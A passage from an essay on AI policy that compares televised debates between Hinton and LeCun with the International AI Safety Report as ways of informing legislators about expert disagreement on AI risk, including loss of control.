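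The 2025 International AI Safety Report described broad agreement among experts that the models of the time couldn't escape human control. Experts differed greatly about the next several years. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. A minister could learn from the report that experts disagreed mainly about future models, which she might miss if she only watched Hinton and LeCun argue on television.

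The paper also identifies where research is missing. Officials can address a gap in the evidence, for example by paying for a study or requiring companies to release data, but they can do very little about a disagreement between two eminent men.

| | A panel with Hinton and LeCun | The *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| How opinion appears | One on each side, whatever the real balance | A range of views on each question |
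| Fields covered | Mainly machine learning | Many |
| Chance to challenge an expert | Immediate, in front of the officials | During drafting, mostly out of sight |
| How recent the evidence is | Up to the day | Months old at publication |
| Typical weakness | Officials remember the better speaker | Careful wording can hide who is in the majority |

The report's biggest disadvantage is that it is slow. Its February 2026 edition came out before the Hugging Face attack and that summer's models. Shorter updates between editions help, but a senator voting in September 2026 needed newer evidence than the main report contained.

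"Some experts think" is also vague, because it could mean half the field or three people. Koehler's participants at least saw percentages. The writers could survey researchers on each disputed question and publish the results, with separate figures for people in different fields and for those who have worked with unreleased models. Koehler's experiment suggests that they should leave out the lively quotations when they do.

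Sceptics may trust the report less because Bengio also campaigns for a slowdown. His co-authors and the many reviewers limit his influence on the text. Still, appointing a co-chair who doubts that AI could cause extinction would be an easy way to reassure readers, and the co-chair would probably catch some wording that people who share Bengio's worries miss.

The advantage of a debate over a written summary is that legislators can watch how each expert answers the other's objections, which is one of Goldman's tests. They could learn more by sending the panellists the report first and asking each to name the passages he thinks are wrong. Hinton and LeCun would then have to argue about particular evidence, and the legislators would find out how much of the report neither disputes.
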